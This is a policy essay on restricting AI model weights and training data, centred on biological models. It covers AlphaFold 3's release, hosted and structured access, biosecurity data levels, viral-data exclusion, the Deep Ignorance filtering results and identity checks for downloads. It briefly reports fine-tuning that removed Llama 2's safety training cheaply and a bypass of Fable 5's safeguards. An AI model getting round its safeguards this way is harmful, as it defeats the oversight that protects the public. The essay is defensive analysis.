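Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including potential drugs. When *Nature* published the research in May 2024, DeepMind offered only a web server for non-commercial use and withheld the code and weights. DeepMind said the server balanced access for researchers against commercial interests, according to a later *Nature* report quoted by Human Progress. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, was using AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs.

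More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, according to the biotechnology news outlet GEN, and DeepMind soon promised an open version of AlphaFold 3 within six months. *AlphaFold 3 source code released today* (Goddard, 2024) reported the code's release on 11 November. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial use, but people who wanted the weights had to submit a form and wait two or three days for approval.

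Only academics could apply for the AlphaFold 3 weights, and Data Phoenix notes that DeepMind decides whether to approve each request. Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* describes the released code as inference code, so approved applicants could use it to run the model, but others could not readily use it to train their own.

Other developers trained their own versions anyway, using public data on protein structures and the architecture DeepMind had described in its paper. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Boltz-1 by December 2024, about seven months after the paper. Ouyang, writing for MIT's Jameel Clinic, reports that the researchers wanted a fully open equivalent that companies could also use. According to MIT News, their funders included a US Defense Department programme to find medical countermeasures against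 new threats.

The early reproductions did not match AlphaFold 3 on every task. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* compared it with two open models, Boltz-1 and Chai-1, on predicting how antibodies and immune-cell receptors bind to their targets. Each model produced 100 structures for every complex, and AlphaFold 3 generally did better than both.

Later models overtook AlphaFold 3 in at least some respects. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* credits Boltz-2 with a notable improvement over AlphaFold 3 on structures from 2024 and 2025, particularly those involving antibodies. The Chinese company ByteDance released its own reproduction, Protenix, in January 2025, and *PoseX* (2025) notes that it supports full training. In February 2026 ByteDance released Protenix-v1 under a licence that allows commercial use. According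 to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), the company claims that this is the first open-source model to outperform AlphaFold 3 across a range of benchmarks. ByteDance also says that it kept to AlphaFold 3's training data cutoff, model scale and computing budget for predictions, which would mean that the improvement did not come from newer data or a bigger model.

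An applicant whom DeepMind turns down can download a comparable model, and for some tasks a better one, without needing approval. The application form still partly protects DeepMind's commercial interests, but it now does little for security.

Safety was at most part of the reason for restricting AlphaFold 3. The NTI framework uses a tool that predicts protein interactions as an example of a very low-risk tool that anyone may have. The case is still useful to regulators because the terms excluded drug companies, which had legitimate uses for the model and money to spend on alternatives. Some academics also wanted tools that companies could adopt. A restriction that turned away only a few suspicious applicants would give far fewer people a reason to build a substitute.

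AlphaFold 3 was also relatively easy to copy because its main training data were public. A model trained on private measurements of dangerous viruses would be much harder to reproduce, even from a full description of its design.

### How hosted access works

Publishing code without the weights leaves most people unable to use a model. Hosted access lets people use the model but not inspect or copy it. To explain this, Shevlane treats weights as both a tool that people can use and information that they can copy, so a host can provide the tool while withholding the information.

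Shevlane uses the broader term "structured access" for any arrangement that limits how people use a model and stops them from altering or reproducing it to escape those limits. The API through which OpenAI offered GPT-3 from 2020 is an example. GPT-2's staged release is not, because users could do as they liked with each version they downloaded.

A hosted service typically works as follows.

1. The host loads the weights onto its own servers. The host is usually the developer, but a cloud company, a university or a shared platform can also do the job.
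2. The user registers and receives a login or a key. The host can check the user's identity and ask about the intended use. For GPT-3, OpenAI accepted low-risk uses such as extracting keywords, banned others such as spam, and decided case by case on uses such as writing social media posts.
3. The user sends a request. The host's software can screen it before the model runs, for example for designs related to a high-risk pathogen, and can check the answer before the user sees it.
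4. The host can log the account, the request and the answer. Even a simple count of each user's requests can reveal unusual activity.
5. The host can set a quota. The free AlphaFold Server allows 30 jobs a day, according to *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*. Quotas also make it harder to copy a model by training a new one on its answers.
6. If the host suspects misuse, it can question the user, refuse further requests or close the account. It can also update the safeguards for everyone or shut the model down.

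*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a developer loses all of these powers over any copy a user downloads. The developer also loses them over a model whose weights are already public. Any company can host that model, and users who dislike one host's rules can choose another or run it themselves.

Hosts are still working out what to monitor. Carter and Butchello consider many methods for monitoring biological tools underdeveloped, and say these methods need investment to catch real risks without hindering useful work. Some experts they interviewed thought that hosting, combined with basic checks on users, would also make it less likely that general-purpose AI models and other bots could use these tools.

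A host sees only the requests that reach it. A user can spread a project over several accounts, or take a design from a hosted model and refine it with a downloaded one. Logs may also reveal honest users' confidential work, such as unpublished research or a company's drug candidates. A regulator that requires logs should specify how long hosts keep them and who may read them.

Users can fine-tune a hosted model if the host offers the service. They upload examples, the host trains a separate version on its own servers, and users query that version without receiving its weights. Shevlane suggests that the developer vet proposed modifications on safety and ethical grounds.

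Some vetting is necessary because fine-tuning can remove safeguards even through an API. *MAIAM* cites one experiment that did this to a closed model and another that removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 for less than $200. A host can detect such an attempt and revoke access, but nobody oversees what people do with downloaded weights.

People who download weights supply their own hardware, but a host has to pay for the servers, build the interface, maintain the software and support users for as long as the service lasts. Commercial hosts can charge for this, but many academic groups have neither the staff nor the budget, and Shevlane acknowledges that the burden may be too great for them. If a regulator ordered a small laboratory to offer its model only through hosted access, the laboratory might have to withdraw it.

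There are two main proposals for sharing the cost. Carter and Butchello want research funders to provide free or cheap servers to developers who manage access properly. Shevlane proposes a central platform that would host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which capabilities. This platform would spread the fixed costs, but keeping many restricted models in one place would make it an attractive target for theft.

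Some models have to run on the user's own hardware. A self-driving car, for example, cannot rely on a constant internet connection. Shevlane reviews several ways to lock these local copies:

- The developer can encrypt the weights so that the model performs well only with a secret key, which protected hardware can store.
- The developer can add extra weights that leave normal performance unchanged but make the model fail if anyone alters them, which prevents fine-tuning.
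- The developer can train a smaller and simpler model on the original's outputs and release that one, which hides the original's structure and is harder to fine-tune.

Shevlane calls this approach an uphill struggle because the user controls the machine the model runs on. A regulator should prefer hosted access wherever a connection is available.

### Working with weights in a protected environment

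Some researchers need access to the weights themselves. A safety researcher may want to find out which internal calculations lead to a dangerous answer, and a biologist may want to change the model's architecture, but an ordinary API allows neither. A protected research environment lets them do this work on the host's machines without taking the weights away. Carter and Butchello suggest it particularly for tools at the two highest risk levels.

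Under one form of hosted access, the host would vet the researcher and the project, then open an account on a system that blocks downloads. The researcher would bring in code and data, examine or fine-tune the model there, and ask to take out the results. The host would check that the results contained no weights before releasing them. Shevlane describes a stricter version in which the researcher never logs in, but sends the host an analysis program to run on the model, and the host returns the results.

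AI companies also need ways for their own staff to work with models without direct access to the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's aim to limit how many people can access model weights without anyone else's approval. Employees would do their normal development work through interfaces that the company could secure against theft. A company that had already built these interfaces could open some of them to outside researchers at a lower cost than a company starting from scratch.

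Some US national laboratories already use tighter arrangements. Carter and Butchello describe one laboratory that lets outsiders use its most sensitive biological design systems only in person and under direct supervision. In another case, laboratory staff run a detailed model of epidemics in the United States at the request of federal agencies, then brief the agencies on the results. The agencies never operate the model themselves, and the computing it needs limits its use.

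Checking what leaves the hosted environment is easier for large models than for small ones. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. If a host let a researcher export 100 megabytes a day, copying out the whole model would take more than 20 years. Protenix-v1 has only 368 million parameters, so copying out all of its weights at the same rate would take about a week. A host of small biological models would have to examine the contents of every export or allow only summary results.

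A host must also decide how closely researchers may examine the model. Shevlane leaves open whether they could study individual neurons, the units that make up a network, without learning enough to rebuild the model. Approved researchers could promise not to share such details, but the host would depend on their honesty, as it does when it hands over weights.

### Reproducibility, publication and dependence on the host

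Many scientists objected to AlphaFold 3's launch because they could not check the results. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told GEN that within an hour of publication colleagues were emailing each other to ask how DeepMind could make claims nobody could test or reproduce. The server let them try the model, but only for certain types of prediction. Users of any hosted model also depend on the version the host currently runs. If the host updates or closes it, nobody can repeat an earlier experiment. A regulator could require hosts to keep old versions available for a fixed period, at least to researchers.

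Some research is impossible without a local copy of the model. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) tested whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same results on different hardware, using several types of Google and Nvidia chips and ordinary processors. The study reports 13,499 runs on 230 targets. Web server users cannot choose the chip, and at 30 jobs a day this many runs would take about 15 months.

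Papers about restricted models are also harder to publish. Carter and Butchello report that most scientific journals and many funders require researchers to share data and tools openly, and several developers had to negotiate with publishers over what they could hold back. The group with the epidemic model found few journals willing to publish its results without open access to the model. *Nature* made an exception for the AlphaFold 3 paper, which it accepted without the code, but a less prominent laboratory may not get one.

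Journals could partly solve this problem by giving reviewers temporary access to the full model, perhaps in a protected environment. One participant in Carter and Butchello's project suggested that journals create or support platforms for the tools they publish. This would satisfy reviewers, but readers who wanted to build on the work would still have to apply to the host.

Hosted access also gives the host power over everyone who relies on it. A developer can deny a competitor access, raise its prices or reserve the best features for its own products. Shevlane accepts that developers may make poor or unaccountable decisions about access, especially if they have a commercial interest, but argues that governments can set standards for who gets access and require hosts to admit outside researchers.

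Shevlane also doubts that open release distributes power as widely as its supporters assume. Publishing a model lets everyone use it without giving anyone a say in how others use it. People who already have power may benefit most, since employers can use AI to monitor their workers, who cannot demand to monitor the boss in return.

Government standards would make hosts more accountable, but they would do less to reassure researchers who distrust the government. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that foreign scientists might find it difficult to use a platform run by the US government. One said that scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. An independent host, with published criteria and a right of appeal, would address these concerns better than a government one.

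Despite these objections, hosting can make a model usable by more people than offering it for download does. Downloaded weights are useful only to people with suitable hardware and the skill to set the model up, whereas a hosted version with a simple interface requires neither. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees gave the example of Galaxy, an online service for analysing biological data. For a model the size of AlphaFold 3, skill is probably a greater obstacle than hardware. Of the later rounds of experiments for which *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* recorded spending, none cost more than $250 in computing. For the largest language models, hardware is a serious obstacle too.

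Hosting widens access only as far as its terms allow. A quota of 30 free jobs a day is enough for a student who works on a few proteins, but not for a company that wants to screen thousands of potential drugs. AlphaFold Server's non-commercial terms exclude the company anyway. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and lets academic researchers download a smaller version to run themselves. But Shevlane considers model size a very imprecise control, because smaller models are generally worse at harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones.

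## Restricting training data

People often confuse two ways of restricting training data. The first limits who may obtain a dataset, so that fewer people can train models on it. The second, data exclusion, leaves hazardous data out of a model's training, so that the published weights never contain what the model would have learned from it.

Limiting access to a dataset affects every developer who would have trained on it, but not existing weights. Excluding data from a model's training set affects only that model, which the developer can then offer to everyone. Exclusion also doesn't change the licence, so the model can stay open-source under the EU's rules.

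The two measures support each other. Someone who downloads a model with a gap in its knowledge may try to fill the gap through further training, and this is harder if the missing data are difficult to get.

### The Biosecurity Data Levels

The most detailed proposal for limiting access to datasets, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026), concerns data about viruses. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper by some of the same researchers, sorts biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from them. It also sets out the controls for each level. BDLs are unrelated to the biosafety levels that laboratories use.

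| Level | What a model could learn | Example of the data | Check on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of particular concern | Most biological data | None, though providers may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Viral genomes and protein structures | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Measurements of which species a virus can infect | Accredited identity |
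| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Results of animal experiments | Approved use |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than known natural strains | Measurements of variants with enhanced effects | Screening in advance |

Each level adds controls to those of the level below. At BDL-1, the data provider logs each download, records the user's intended use, limits how much anyone can download at once and watches for unusual behaviour, such as a large download shortly before someone leaves their job. BDL-2 adds hardware keys and watermarks, hidden marks that could help officials trace a leaked copy. The checks at BDL-2 and BDL-3 resemble identity verification and purpose screening for models, but they apply to people who want to train a model rather than use one.

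At the top two levels, researchers would work with the data inside a trusted research environment, similar to the protected environments where hosts can let researchers examine weights. Health researchers already work this way in systems such as England's OpenSAFELY, though not for large AI training runs.

Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop users from exporting the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. This would extend the control from data to weights, since nobody could publish such a model for download.

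Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to set up an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would write the rules for classifying data. A lead researcher would classify a planned dataset before collecting it. An oversight committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and the researcher could appeal. The rules would bind private companies as well as publicly funded scientists, whereas the main US biosafety guidelines apply only to institutions that accept government research grants.

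### Existing data and outbreaks

The proposal covers only newly created data. Controls have to be in place before a dataset becomes public because, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), nobody can recall high-risk data from the open web. If a regulator closed the official source of a public dataset, careful scientists would apply for access while others used an existing copy.

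This exemption is large because scientists have already published many of the viral genomes and protein structures that would otherwise fall under BDL-1. The proposal would therefore probably matter most for new laboratory measurements at the higher levels.

Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, since fast sharing can save lives. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* cites the World Health Organization's view that sharing pathogen genomes is crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. But the exception would be hard to reverse, because data released during an outbreak stay public after it ends. Laboratories are also likely to produce the most data about a dangerous virus during an outbreak.

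The levels depend on the assumption that functional data, which are measurements of what a virus does, matter most. Bloomfield and colleagues give these data the greatest weight because a genome alone is a poor guide to how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people. They acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses reproduce. If models can learn the dangerous properties from sequences already public, restricting new functional data will achieve much less. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts have similar doubts, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

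### What ESM3 and Evo 2 left out

Two developers of open biological models have voluntarily excluded viral data. EvolutionaryScale did so for the downloadable, 1.4-billion-parameter version of ESM3. The *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* states that the company removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The company still trained the model on 2.78 billion natural proteins.

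EvolutionaryScale did not remove viral data from the training sets of its other ESM3 models. The largest has 98 billion parameters, according to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*. The company therefore combined two controls. It excluded viral data when training weights that it would release, and it provided access to more capable models through its own servers.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the exclusion made the open ESM3 model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but barely affected its predictions for other proteins.

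Evo 2 is a DNA model that Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, built with Nvidia and several universities. It learned from 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) announced the release of its weights, code and training data, so Evo 2 is far more open than ESM3. Arc Institute left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data but kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. Keeping them preserved a useful ability, as scientists have since used Evo 2 to design working ones, which might one day treat infections that antibiotics cannot.

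In a March 2026 statement about Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, the developers reported that excluding data from training had weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. When testers tried to make it generate proteins from disease-causing viruses, the results were "effectively random". By then, people had downloaded Evo 2 models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone. Unlike an access restriction added later, the exclusion applied to all of those copies.

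Further training on the excluded data can restore some of the lost abilities, so exclusion is a weak safeguard when those data are public, as most of the relevant protein data are. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the excluded data.

Their experiments give some support to data controls. The researchers trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Excluding these proteins made the models worse at viral tasks but left their performance on other proteins largely intact, and the effect grew with model size. When the researchers excluded only some viruses, the loss mostly stayed within the excluded families. This suggests that the models could not easily generalize from one viral family to another, which the BDLs assume.

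Excluding only viruses that infect humans also had a substantial effect on the 650-million-parameter model's viral performance, though it removed just 0.11% of the dataset. Excluding all viruses and closely related proteins removed 4.8%, but the effect was only about 1.6 times as large.

The study has important limits. It used one family of models and trained each version once. It also tested predictions about viral proteins, not whether anyone could use the models to cause harm.

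Voluntary exclusion is also fragile because later developers may choose differently. Biohub (2026), a nonprofit that now develops the ESM family, openly released a newer protein model, ESMC, in May. *ESMC 6B*, the model card for the largest version, describes a safety assessment before release but no exclusion of viral data. Biohub's hosted platform restricts requests involving controlled pathogens and toxins, but those limits do not apply to downloaded weights. Excluding viral data from an older model reduces marginal risk only until a comparable model without that gap is available.

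### The Deep Ignorance experiments

Virus data are fairly easy to exclude from a biological model because databases label each sequence with its source. A language model learns from ordinary text, so its developer must first find the hazardous parts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether developers could do this at a reasonable cost. The researchers, mainly from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text.

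They used a language model to compile a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed any document that contained at least two of the terms, which excluded 8.42% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage that used more specialised material. A weaker filter sent flagged documents from the final stage to a second model, which checked whether they were about the unwanted subjects. This filter removed 4.96% of documents at that stage. Running the second model took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

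To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that can be used for good or harm. The questions are fairly harmless, but knowing the answers serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone, and made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

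On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, although some safeguards added after training suppressed the knowledge more than filtering did on that version. The researchers found no loss on tests of common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology. They caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests don't detect.

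The more important result for open weights was that the exclusion held up under further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text quickly undid one of those safeguards but did not bring back the filtered knowledge. This matters because many people fine-tune the models they download for innocent reasons and might otherwise remove the protections by accident.

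*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that models acquire most of their core knowledge during initial training. Safeguards added later tend to hide knowledge that the weights still contain.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a lot in absolute terms, since anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get, noting that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Data on genuinely dangerous subjects might require rarer expertise. The strength of an exclusion therefore again depends on how available the missing data are.

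Filtering also does not stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models performed well on questions about biological threats when they received a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up what was missing from its training data. This limitation may matter less because a person with the same tool could find the passage without the model, but a capable model might explain or combine material that the person would not understand.

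More recent work has made it harder to teach a model the withheld knowledge later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text, as a stand-in for dangerous material, and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. At one billion parameters, their model needed more than 20 times as much later training on medical text to match an unfiltered model as one trained only on filtered data did. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts filtering among the most durable defences for open-weight models, but advises developers not to rely on it alone.

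A developer could support partial access more directly by training a model so that knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in a small part of the weights, then removing that part before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that this produces two models, and that the developer could reserve the complete one for trusted users. A regulator could then let everyone download the reduced model and apply identity verification or purpose screening only to the complete one.

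### When data are the bottleneck

Limiting access to data works best when the data are new, expensive and experimental. High-quality biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a chapter from a US National Academies report. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu and colleagues, identifies the lack of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models.

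A laboratory that has just measured thousands of viral variants may hold the only copy of the results, as a developer does before a model's first release. Outsiders can't recreate the data from a description. They would have to repeat the experiments, which requires equipment, skill and safety approvals. The students who copied GPT-2, by contrast, could rebuild its dataset because the web pages were still online.

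This barrier may weaken. Pannu and colleagues describe automated "cloud labs" that researchers pay to use remotely, and AI systems that can direct laboratory robots. If these make experiments much cheaper, controlling one laboratory's data will delay others less, and a regulator may need to focus more on who can order the experiments.

Restricting data also makes models harder to assess. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that when a developer has access to proprietary or state-controlled datasets, outsiders cannot easily judge what its model might be able to do. A regulator that restricts a dataset should therefore ensure that independent evaluators can use it.

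Restricting training data does very little about a model that is already public. The weights retain what the model learned even if every copy of the dataset disappears. A developer can train a replacement without the hazardous data, but must pay for another training run. If a regulator finds that a downloadable model is dangerous, data restrictions would mainly limit its successors.

### General-purpose models and the open web

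The BDLs would be hard to adapt to general-purpose language models. Developers train these models mostly on text from the open web, so no laboratory or database controls the supply and there is no obvious place to check users. A government could still restrict a few specialised collections, such as unpublished military research, but developers don't need those to build a capable general model.

Exclusion is more practical, but web text is hard to filter. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), point out that unwanted material often appears inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents also removes good data. Filters must also work in many languages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that researchers have not yet established which training content produces which abilities.

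Some dangers have no separate body of hazardous text to remove. Finding a security flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit it, so a developer could not remove a model's ability to exploit flaws without damaging its ability to fix them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as using toxic language or agreeing to harmful requests. Virology fits the first description much better than hacking or fraud does.

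It is also uncertain how well the results apply to the most advanced models. O'Brien and colleagues' models were weaker than other open models of their size, and a much more capable model might infer some missing facts from the remaining data. However, Maiwald and colleagues found in their work on proteins that filtering had a stronger effect on larger models, and they cite two studies that found the same for language models, though the largest of those language models had only five billion parameters.

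Most leading developers already filter their training data to some extent, according to Rathi and Radford, but O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that the companies that mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they had removed or how they had checked the results. A regulator cannot tell from the weights which documents a developer left out. It would need the developer's filtering records, which the European Commission could request for a general-purpose model. It would also need tests of whether the model lacks the knowledge that filtering was meant to remove and how much further training would restore it.

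## Verifying who downloads a model

A regulator can allow people to download a model's weights and still require the developer to verify who they are. Verifying their identities does not show what they intend to do with the model. It also has to happen before the download, because a developer who later discovers a false name cannot get the copy back.

### Five checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What it shows | What it costs | What it leaves unknown |
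|---|---|---|---|
| Account and email address | Someone can read messages sent to that address | Almost nothing, since software does the work | The person's real name, and how many other accounts they have |
| Institutional email address | A university, company or agency has given someone an account | Little for a well-known institution, some staff time for an unfamiliar one | Whether the person still works there, and whether somebody else is using the account |
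| Government identity document | A state has issued a document in that name, if the document is genuine | A fee or staff time for each applicant, and secure storage for any copies | Whether the document belongs to the person who sent it |
| Video call | A live person matches the document and can talk about their work | Staff time for every applicant | Whether the face and voice are real |
| Sanctions-list match | The name is not on an official list of people and organisations with whom the developer may not deal | Little for the search, more for resolving false matches | Whether the applicant is acting for someone on the list |

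The sanctions-list match comes last because it depends on the other checks. An applicant who invents a name will pass it. Common names and names transliterated from other alphabets also produce false matches that someone has to review by hand.

Video calls are weaker evidence of identity than they used to be, because AI can now imitate faces and voices. Asking applicants about their work may be more useful. For example, a reviewer who asks a virologist about a recent experiment can learn something that documents don't show, but only if the reviewer knows some virology.

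Developers can combine checks that fail in different ways. Someone who steals a researcher's email password can pass the institutional check but will struggle to produce the researcher's passport.

### What the Hugging Face gate can check

Hugging Face lets developers put a model behind an access request form and decide what to check about applicants. Developers can add questions to the form, but the answers are self-reported.

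If approval is automatic, a stranger who types the name of a famous university gets the same access as someone who works there. A developer who approves requests manually can verify the answers before granting access.

Stronger checks have to take place outside the platform. When Meta first released Llama 2, users had to request access on the company's own website. A developer can do the same by asking for each applicant's Hugging Face username, running its own checks, and using a script to grant access to those who pass. A regulator could require document checks through the same process. The developer would also need to confirm that the username belongs to the person it verified, since an applicant could enter someone else's.

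Developers of gated models can also block users in the European Union. The platform estimates a user's location from their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The address doesn't show the user's nationality, and a user can disguise their location by connecting through a server in another country.

### The NTI checks by risk level

Carter and Butchello match identity checks to the four risk levels in the NTI framework. These are the checks for people who want the full model:

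- **Level 1:** There are no checks.
- **Level 2:** Software checks an email address or phone number. The developer confirms that the applicant belongs to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI tools. The evidence can be an institutional address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation. If the institution is unfamiliar, the developer looks for a website or other public information.
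- **Level 3:** The developer also speaks to the applicant by phone or video, or checks a government document. It looks for a link to the scientific community, such as publications, conference attendance or an employer with a relevant mission. The applicant completes training on preventing misuse, if a course exists.
- **Level 4:** The developer also checks the applicant's project.

Carter and Butchello based these checks on how companies that make DNA to order screen their customers. Level 2 resembles the screening for a harmless sequence. If a sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the companies often go beyond even level 4 and ask for signed approval from the biosafety officer at the customer's institution.

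It makes some sense to check people who download models less strictly than people who order DNA, because a model supplies only a design and the user still has to make the physical material. But a DNA company can refuse a customer's next order, whereas someone who has downloaded a model can produce as many designs as they like.

Many of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought level 2 registration would reduce risk without burdening users much. Some developers would still find it hard to maintain registration for years, particularly at institutions with little money or high staff turnover. Levels 3 and 4 would need more staff and continuing support.

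Phone calls and document checks would work for general-purpose models too, but the number of users would be a problem. Even Evo 2, a specialised DNA model, had more than 100,000 downloads from Hugging Face. If each download had required a ten-minute video call, the calls would have taken over 16,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's working time. Some people download a model more than once, so fewer calls would be needed, but a popular language model has far more users.

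### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals from two models. The company had no reliable way to do this, so it shut out everyone. The models were hosted rather than downloadable, but the case shows that a strict identity rule requires a reliable way to check who users are.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it for defensive cybersecurity.

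On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. His letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, imposed a licence requirement until further notice on exports or transfers of either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that this included foreign nationals in the United States, even the company's own employees.

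Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a person counts as foreign under these rules if they are neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. Organisations incorporated abroad count too. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export").

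Anthropic therefore needed to know its users' residence status as well as their nationality. A French passport would not have shown whether its holder was eligible, since a French citizen with permanent residence in Texas could use the models but a French tourist there could not.

Lutnick's stated concern was much narrower than the ban. According to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could use the models. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that less capable models could find the same software flaws. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using military-intelligence rules to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

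Nationality was a poor test of that risk. It excluded millions of people with no connection to any intelligence service, and an intelligence service could still have recruited an American or used a stolen American identity.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably verify customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all of them, including Americans.

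More time would have solved only part of the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many people reach a model without logging in to the developer's service, for example through an employer's internal tool or an automated agent. Even if Anthropic had verified that a customer was an American company, it would not have known which employee was behind a request. The law firm advised companies to find out which of their foreign staff and contractors could reach the models, directly or indirectly.

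The government eased the order in two steps. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, the list covered roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The exemption included their foreign employees and Anthropic's. In effect, Commerce now checked each person's employer instead of their nationality, which was much easier.

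On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained an additional safeguard against the reported bypass. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of misuse, help with joint research and work on a common industry standard. None of these commitments involved checking users' nationality, so nobody learned whether such a check could have worked.

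According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

### What a nationality test would mean for downloads

Nationality would be easier to check for a download than for a hosted service. Anthropic would have had to identify the person behind each request immediately, but a developer needs to verify each downloader only once and can take several days to do it. Hugging Face's country question would not be enough, since an applicant can choose any country and the answer doesn't establish citizenship or residence status. The developer would need to see the applicant's passport or residence permit.

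Wrongly approving someone would matter much more for a downloadable model, however, because the developer cannot undo the download. If Anthropic had admitted the wrong person, it could have refused that person's next request. Wrongful rejections can be corrected in either case, and Anthropic corrected its exclusion of everyone else in less than three weeks. Downloadable models therefore justify stricter checks than hosted services need, together with a quick appeal for people who fail them.

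The timing of an order would also matter. Anthropic could comply the same evening because every request went through servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. If Fable 5's weights had been downloadable for those three days, the company could have blocked new downloads, but existing copies would have kept working.

Verifying who downloads a model also doesn't control who they share it with. Hugging Face approves individuals, so an American engineer could pass the check and put the weights on a company server that foreign colleagues also use. Under the deemed-export rule, this might count as an export even if everyone involved is in the United States.

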